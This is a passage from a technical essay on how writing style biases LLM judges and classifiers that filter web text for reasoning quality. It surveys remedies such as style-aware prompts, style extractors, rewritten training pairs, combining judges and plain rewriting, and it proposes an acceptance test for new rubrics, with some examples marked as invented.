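Selecting text by genre also helps show what filters may be losing. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of twelve registers and averaged each model's results on nine benchmarks. They use "register" more broadly than academic style, to mean kinds of text such as news, instructions and song lyrics. Opinion writing, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, came fourth, while news did surprisingly badly.

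Models trained on mixtures of text categories did better than those trained on single categories. Myntti and colleagues added opinion writing to a mix of instructions, descriptions and texts that combine instruction with information. This greatly improved the results, and the mix then outperformed FineWeb. The addition helped on both MMLU and tests of everyday common sense. Much of the web's informal argument is opinion writing, so a filter that removes it for its tone may discard useful training data.

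These results don't show that the arguments themselves helped, since opinion pieces also contain everyday knowledge and varied language. Casual writing isn't always useful, as adding forum discussions and transcribed speech lowered the average. The comparison was with FineWeb, not FineWeb-Edu, so it doesn't show that opinion writing would improve on an educational filter.

### Why better models don't validate a reasoning score

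A benchmark gain measures the effect of a whole selection, whereas a reasoning score is supposed to describe a single document. In the invented collection of 1,000 pages, selecting by register alone raised the share of sound pages, so a model trained on that selection might well do better on reasoning tests.

Treating benchmark gains as validation would also lead to the odd conclusion that the writing-style rating in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments measures reasoning better than their reasoning rating does, because the style rating brought a larger gain.

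Most of the benchmarks in these studies ask short questions with one correct answer. They can show whether a model knows some science or can complete a sentence sensibly, but they rarely test whether it notices a missing comparison group or describes an opponent's position fairly. These abilities matter to a developer who wants a model to learn from sound arguments and fair treatment of opponents. Consider two invented comments on speed cameras:

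> I want the cameras. But the people calling them a cash grab have a point, because the city put two of them on streets where nobody crashes. If the city moved those two, the rest would still make sense.

> Opposition to automated enforcement is largely attributable to insufficient engagement with the road-safety literature. Such objections therefore do not warrant substantive consideration in policy design.

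The casual writer gives the opponents' best reason and changes the proposal to address it, while the formal writer dismisses the opponents without answering any of their reasons. A filter that favors formal writing drops the casual comment and keeps the formal one, and the model's score on a science exam is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

The training experiments described here did not vary soundness and style separately, so what a model would learn from many such choices is conjecture. It might come to treat a scholarly tone as a sign of a good argument and imitate the tone without the reasoning. It might also learn to reason well from the many scholarly texts that are sound, or later training might correct the association. To find out, a developer could train two models on texts with the same topics and style, giving one mostly sound arguments and the other mostly flawed ones, and then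 test how well each finds flaws in new arguments, both casual and scholarly.

### Whose writing a filter drops

A filter that prefers certain styles can also favor the people who write in them. Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of GPT-3's filter to score newspapers from 968 US high schools, then compared each newspaper's average score with data about the school and its area. With the other factors held constant, a newspaper from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than one from an entirely urban county. Scores rose by about 1 point for every 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree and for every doubling of home values.

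Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, the regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between the newspapers of two public schools. One school has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The other has 2,000 students and is in a county that is 10% rural, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000.

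Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's location is a poor predictor of its score. Students in different places may also write about different subjects, and the regression on schools doesn't separate subject from style. Classifiers newer than GPT-3's filter may score documents differently.

Wettig and colleagues found related patterns when they applied their newer ratings to web pages that identify their authors' roles. They selected 10% of the pages by weighted sampling, so a group unaffected by the rating would keep about 10% of its pages. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of pages associated with postdoctoral fellows but only 6% of those associated with quilters or with the word "mommy". Selecting for writing style kept 8% of pages associated with YouTubers. Differences between world regions were smaller.

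A rating that favors postdoctoral fellows is reasonable for finding text that requires expertise. Using the same rating to find good reasoning would be a mistake, because a quilter can argue as soundly as a researcher. The imbalances grew much larger when Wettig and colleagues kept only the highest-rated pages, which is closer to how a filter with a fixed cutoff works.

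## What makes a scorer less sensitive to style?

Training on rewritten texts has helped more than telling a judge to ignore style. No remedy tested so far removes the influence of style, though some reduce it, and some also remove part of what the score should measure. A developer can change the prompt, the information the judge receives, the training data, the finished scores or the documents. Most of the remedies are affordable for the few hundred thousand pages that an annotator model grades, but not for billions.

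### Telling the judge to ignore style

Ji and colleagues prompted the judges in SciStyleBench, their test with research ideas, to consider the influence of style before scoring. The three averages for the four general-purpose judges each moved by at most 0.05, partly because individual judges changed in opposite directions. Qwen3.5-4B got worse, giving the higher score to the idea with better substance in 75% of pairs, down from 80%, and to a strong, plainly written idea over a weak, well-packaged one in 77%, down from 90%. Qwen3.5-27B improved on the same two measures, from 46% to 73% and from 57% to 77%, but its scores also moved more when only the style changed.

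Soumik tested more general prompting strategies. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A combined method, which added a five-part rubric and judged each pair in both orders, gave 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4, worse than its baseline, and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely better than its baseline. It also moved four of the five judges further towards longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench still rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, so better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has become less biased.

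Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The other four judges showed no statistically significant change. Soumik also recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but did not test that instruction.

The combined method cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, grading FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 sample pages would cost about $460 with Gemini or $6,900 with Claude, and grading a billion pages would cost about $1 million or $15 million. Web pages are often longer than chatbot answers, which would raise the price.

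Any change to a prompt can alter verdicts, even one that preserves its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving the exceptions in a written policy to the front, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond a judge's ordinary variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that rewording a request lowered agreement on all of them, by far the most on the task with ordered grades. A developer who adds "ignore the style" and sees 5% of grades change should therefore compare that figure with the effect of a rewording that preserves the prompt's meaning.

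### Describing the style to the judge

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleExtractor, a small model that reads a text before the judge does. It identifies the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral presentation, and writes a short warning, for example not to reward wordiness. The judge, which needs no further training, then scores the original text with this note provided alongside it.

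To train the extractor, Ji and colleagues ran a judge with an ideal note and with the extractor's note, and adjusted the extractor until the two sets of scores were similar. For one judge, they trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B as the extractor on 2,000 pairs. They also tried notes from a strong language model that hadn't been trained this way. The table gives averages for the four general-purpose judges.

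| Method | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Better substance scores higher | Strong plain idea beats weak packaged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from an untrained model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from SciStyleExtractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The extractor mostly helped the judges recognize substance. The effect of style on scores fell only slightly on average, and it rose for two of the four judges, from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of that rise may be harmless, because the index counts random variation as bias. A judge that starts to use more of the scale can separate good ideas from bad ones more often, but its scores may also vary more at random.

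The untrained notes made judges overcorrect. With them, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the strong plain idea every time, but style changed its scores twice as much as before, and it identified the better substance in only 50% of pairs, down from 80%. In the last column of the table, the weak idea always has the persuasive packaging, so a judge can score perfectly there by marking down packaging without assessing either idea. The extractor's 0.899 may partly reflect the same shortcut, so its gain in the middle column is better evidence.

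SciStyleBench's styles include wordy, visionary and confident writing, but not casual or academic register. An extractor for web pages would need its own training pairs. It would also add a model call for every page, which is practical for an annotator's sample but not for the full collection. An extractor also doesn't help every judge much. When OpenReviewer received papers from the same field as background, it identified better substance in 0% of pairs without the extractor and 2% with it.

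### Training on rewritten examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data of four reward models. They selected pairs of answers in which people had preferred one and neither had the unwanted feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected answer. Training on these new pairs taught the models to prefer the answer people had chosen over the one with the added feature. The method needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, though for jargon and lists it also needed some ordinary pairs.

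The results were clearest for jargon and vagueness. After training, the reward models chose the version with jargon 26 percentage points less often (95% interval 13 to 39), and their disagreement with people fell by 17 points (3 to 31). Their preference for longer answers fell by 15 points, but their disagreement with people on length fell by only 3 (interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise). Average performance on RewardBench hardly changed.

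Disagreement with people rose by about 5 points for lists and 4 for flattery, though both changes could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favored these features more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer of a training pair, so a model can learn that jargon, for example, is a fault rather than irrelevant.

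A developer could adapt the method to a document classifier by giving casual and scholarly versions of the same argument the same grade. If *x*c and *x*s are the two versions, training would minimize

Σ (score(*x*) − grade(*x*))² + λ Σ (score(*x*s) − score(*x*c))²,

where the first sum runs over the graded pages and the second over the rewritten pairs. A larger λ puts more weight on treating the two versions alike.

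The training set also needs versions with damaged arguments, written in both registers and given lower grades. Otherwise the classifier could reduce the second sum by giving every page a similar score. Writing four versions of each of 5,000 pages would produce 20,000 texts, about 4% of the number that Llama 3 graded for FineWeb-Edu. Running the finished classifier would take the same compute as before, so this is the most practical remedy for a whole web collection.

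Training on these pairs could still fail in two ways. First, the FineWeb-Edu classifier learns only a set of weights for the output of an existing embedding model. If that output represents careful reasoning and formal style in much the same way, training the classifier to ignore style will also make it ignore reasoning, and the developer would have to retrain the embedding model too. Second, if the annotator model gives higher grades to scholarly prose because of its style, the grades on hundreds of thousands of ordinary pages will reinforce that bias, and a few thousand pairs may not be enough to correct it. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied only reward models, so the size of the benefit for document classifiers is unknown.

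### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias that they share. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use rewritten texts to find out which judges, and which combinations of judges, react to style. Each judge scores some texts before and after a change that should not matter, such as new formatting. If Δ is the list of changes in the judges' scores for one text, the method averages ΔΔᵀ over all the texts to get a matrix *G*, which records how the judges' scores move together. It then corrects each text's list of scores *x*:

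corrected *x* = *x* − α *Gx* / λmax,

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of *G* and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Finally, it combines the corrected scores with weights that favor variation between texts and penalize sensitivity to the rewrites.

The correction works only if the judges respond to style and to quality in different proportions. Suppose there are two judges and the correction is applied at full strength (α = 1). If a scholarly rewrite raises judge A's score by 1 point and doesn't change judge B's, the correction sets all of A's scores to zero, and the result depends entirely on B. If the rewrite raises both scores by 1 point, the correction subtracts the average of the two scores from each. When both judges give a sound text 4 and a flawed one 2, every corrected score is zero, so the corrected scores no longer distinguish the two texts.

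Shin and Sala use texts with known correct scores to choose α, the weighting and the types of rewrite. On three of their 12 datasets the best α was zero, so any improvement came from the weights alone. Compared with the best existing method on each dataset, VoirDire reduced the average error by 7.4% on six grading tasks and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on six others. For ratings of conference papers on a scale of 1 to 10, the error fell from 1.96 to 1.86. VoirDire did slightly worse than the best alternative at detecting toxic comments. The comparison with simple averaging is uneven because VoirDire uses known scores and averaging does not.

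In a separate test, Shin and Sala used answers to which GPT-4 had added references. The additions changed VoirDire's combined score by an average of 0.23 points, compared with 0.33 for a simple average of the judges' scores. Some of the rewritten answers also contained new facts, so part of the change may be justified. Calibrating on decorative formatting reduced the effect of references almost as much as calibrating on references themselves, so a developer may not need to anticipate every stylistic feature.

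Eight pairs per type of rewrite gave most of the benefit on the grading tasks. Running the judges takes more resources than making the pairs, because VoirDire used 11 or 20 judges for every text. Using that many could be feasible for an annotator's sample, and the judges' combined grades could then train a small classifier.

### Adjusting scores afterwards

Another approach is to predict each page's score from its length and register, and subtract the prediction. This takes almost no compute once a small program has measured each page's style, but it can remove real differences in reasoning. Length-controlled win rates, which Soumik mentions, correct for length in chatbot comparisons.

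In an invented example, a scorer gives each of six pages a score equal to its true reasoning quality. Careful authors in this collection tend to write formally.

| Page | Register | True quality and original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scholarly | 5 | 3 |
| B | Scholarly | 4 | 2 |
| C | Scholarly | 3 | 1 |
| D | Casual | 3 | 3 |
| E | Casual | 2 | 2 |
| F | Casual | 1 | 1 |

The scholarly pages average 4 and the casual ones 2, so a regression attributes two points to register and the adjustment subtracts them. Page C now scores below page E, although page C's reasoning is better. The adjustment gives an unbiased scorer a two-point bias against scholarly prose. More generally, if reasoning and register correlate at *r*, removing everything that register predicts from a perfect score leaves a correlation of √(1 − *r*²) with true quality, or 0.8 when *r* is 0.6.

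The solution is to estimate the effect of register by rewriting pages instead of comparing different ones. Rewriting a page would not change this scorer's score, so the correct adjustment is zero. For the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia style raised scores by an average of 0.30 points, but the tea review gained 2.24 and the binary-code page lost 0.02. Subtracting the average would correct the typical page but leave large errors in individual pages.

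Another option is to rank pages within each register and keep the same share of each. This guarantees casual pages a place but assumes both groups contain the same proportion of good arguments. In the invented collection of 1,000 pages, 400 of the 500 academic pages and 100 of the 500 casual ones are sound. A perfect scorer that keeps the best 500 overall keeps every sound page. If it must keep 250 from each register, it keeps 250 sound academic pages and all 100 sound casual ones, then fills the remaining 150 places with flawed casual pages.

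Ranking within registers also doesn't improve a scorer's ability to judge reasoning. A scorer that responds only to register would choose pages at random within each group. It would keep about 250 sound pages, compared with 400 under a single ranking, but about 50 of the 250 would be casual, compared with none before. A better version of this method sets a separate cutoff for each register, using human ratings to find the scores at which pages are equally likely to be sound. Even then, a scorer may favor the most formal pages within the casual group.

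### Rewriting every document in plain style

If style distorts the score, a developer can have a language model rewrite every page in the same plain style, score the rewrites, and keep the original pages whose rewrites score highly. The prompt has to specify the target style, because one that requires only the same meaning, like the neutral prompt in *Content vs. Form*, could leave a scholarly text scholarly.

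Limited evidence suggests that plain rewriting preserves content. In a study by Ji and colleagues, two annotators compared 40 research ideas with versions that had the rhetoric removed, and judged that 95% of those versions kept the scientific substance. Web pages are often longer and less orderly than research ideas, so a rewriter has more chances to change their content.

A plain rewrite can repair a flawed argument. In the scholarly camera text from the first example, a 44% reduction "confirms the causal efficacy of camera deployment". A rewrite might say, "Crashes fell by 44% after the city put in the cameras." That is true and omits the unsupported conclusion, so the scorer would give the text credit for caution that its author didn't show. A rewrite can also damage a sound argument. If the casual text is shortened to "Crashes fell after a bad year, so the cameras may not have worked,"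 it loses the proposal to check similar streets without cameras.

Better instructions may not stop a plain rewrite from changing a document's content. Chen and colleagues found that their padding added claims. Three revisions of the prompt failed to stop this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases worked much better. A similar program could compare numbers, negations and hedges before and after a plain rewrite, though it would not detect that the rewrite had left out a comparison group.

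Rewriting a 1,000-token page with an 8-billion-parameter language model also takes nearly 300 times as much computation as scoring it with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so reading the page and writing a version of the same length takes about 3.2 × 10¹³ operations. The classifier's embedding model has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations.

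Rewriting only the annotator's sample would take less work. The annotator would grade the plain versions, and the small classifier would learn to predict those grades from the original pages. This would keep the annotator's preference for formal prose out of the grades. The classifier could still rely on formal prose wherever it accompanies good reasoning, so it would also need the casual and scholarly training pairs.

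Removing only the formatting is much simpler. Soumik recommends making formatting uniform before judging, and a short program can delete headings and bold type from billions of pages. The program should keep tables and equations, since they may contain the evidence.

### An acceptance test for a new rubric

Before using a new reasoning rubric, a developer can test whether its grades depend on the argument or the style. The procedure below combines Chen and colleagues' safeguards with the four-version design from the camera example.

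1. Choose 200 pages with sound arguments from the collection that the filter will process, half of them casual and half scholarly. Exclude any page used to write the rubric or train the scorer.
2. Have one model write four versions of each page, with the argument either intact or damaged and the style either casual or scholarly. The damage should vary, for example by removing a comparison group, deleting a necessary hedge or extending a claim to more people.
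3. Have a model from a different family check for accidental changes. Then ask three people whether each edit changed the strength of the argument, without telling them which version is the edited one. Drop any type of edit on which they agree less than 75% of the time, and report how many texts this removes.
4. Train a simple predictor to tell intact from damaged versions using only length, punctuation and formatting. If it succeeds, the edits leave surface clues, and the developer should rewrite them.
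5. Grade every version separately, using a model from a third family. Repeat the grading once with the same prompt and once with the rubric's sections in a different order.
6. Apply the filter's real cutoff. Report invariance (*S*) for the changes of style and sensitivity (*R*) for the damaged arguments, counting only changes from keep to discard in *R*.

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Chen and colleagues required an *S* of at least 0.90 when comparing judges. They set no minimum for *R*, so the 0.50 used here is only an example. The results for these three rubrics are invented.

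| Rubric | Same verdict when repeated | *S* | *R* | Sound casual version outscores flawed scholarly one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 54% | Fail |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 69% | Fail |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 85% | Pass |

Rubric 3 is the only one that meets both standards, although rubric 1 would look best in a test of style alone and rubric 2 in a test of damaged arguments alone. With 200 pairs, rubric 3's *S* is 0.93, give or take about 0.04, so a cautious developer would test more pages before relying on it. The developer should also report *R* for each type of damage, because a rubric can have a good average and still fail to detect missing hedges.

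The small classifier needs the same test after training, because it makes the final decision about each page. If the annotator model passes and the classifier fails, the rubric is probably not the problem. The developer should then add more pairs of casual and scholarly texts to the classifier's training data, or use an embedding model that represents arguments better.
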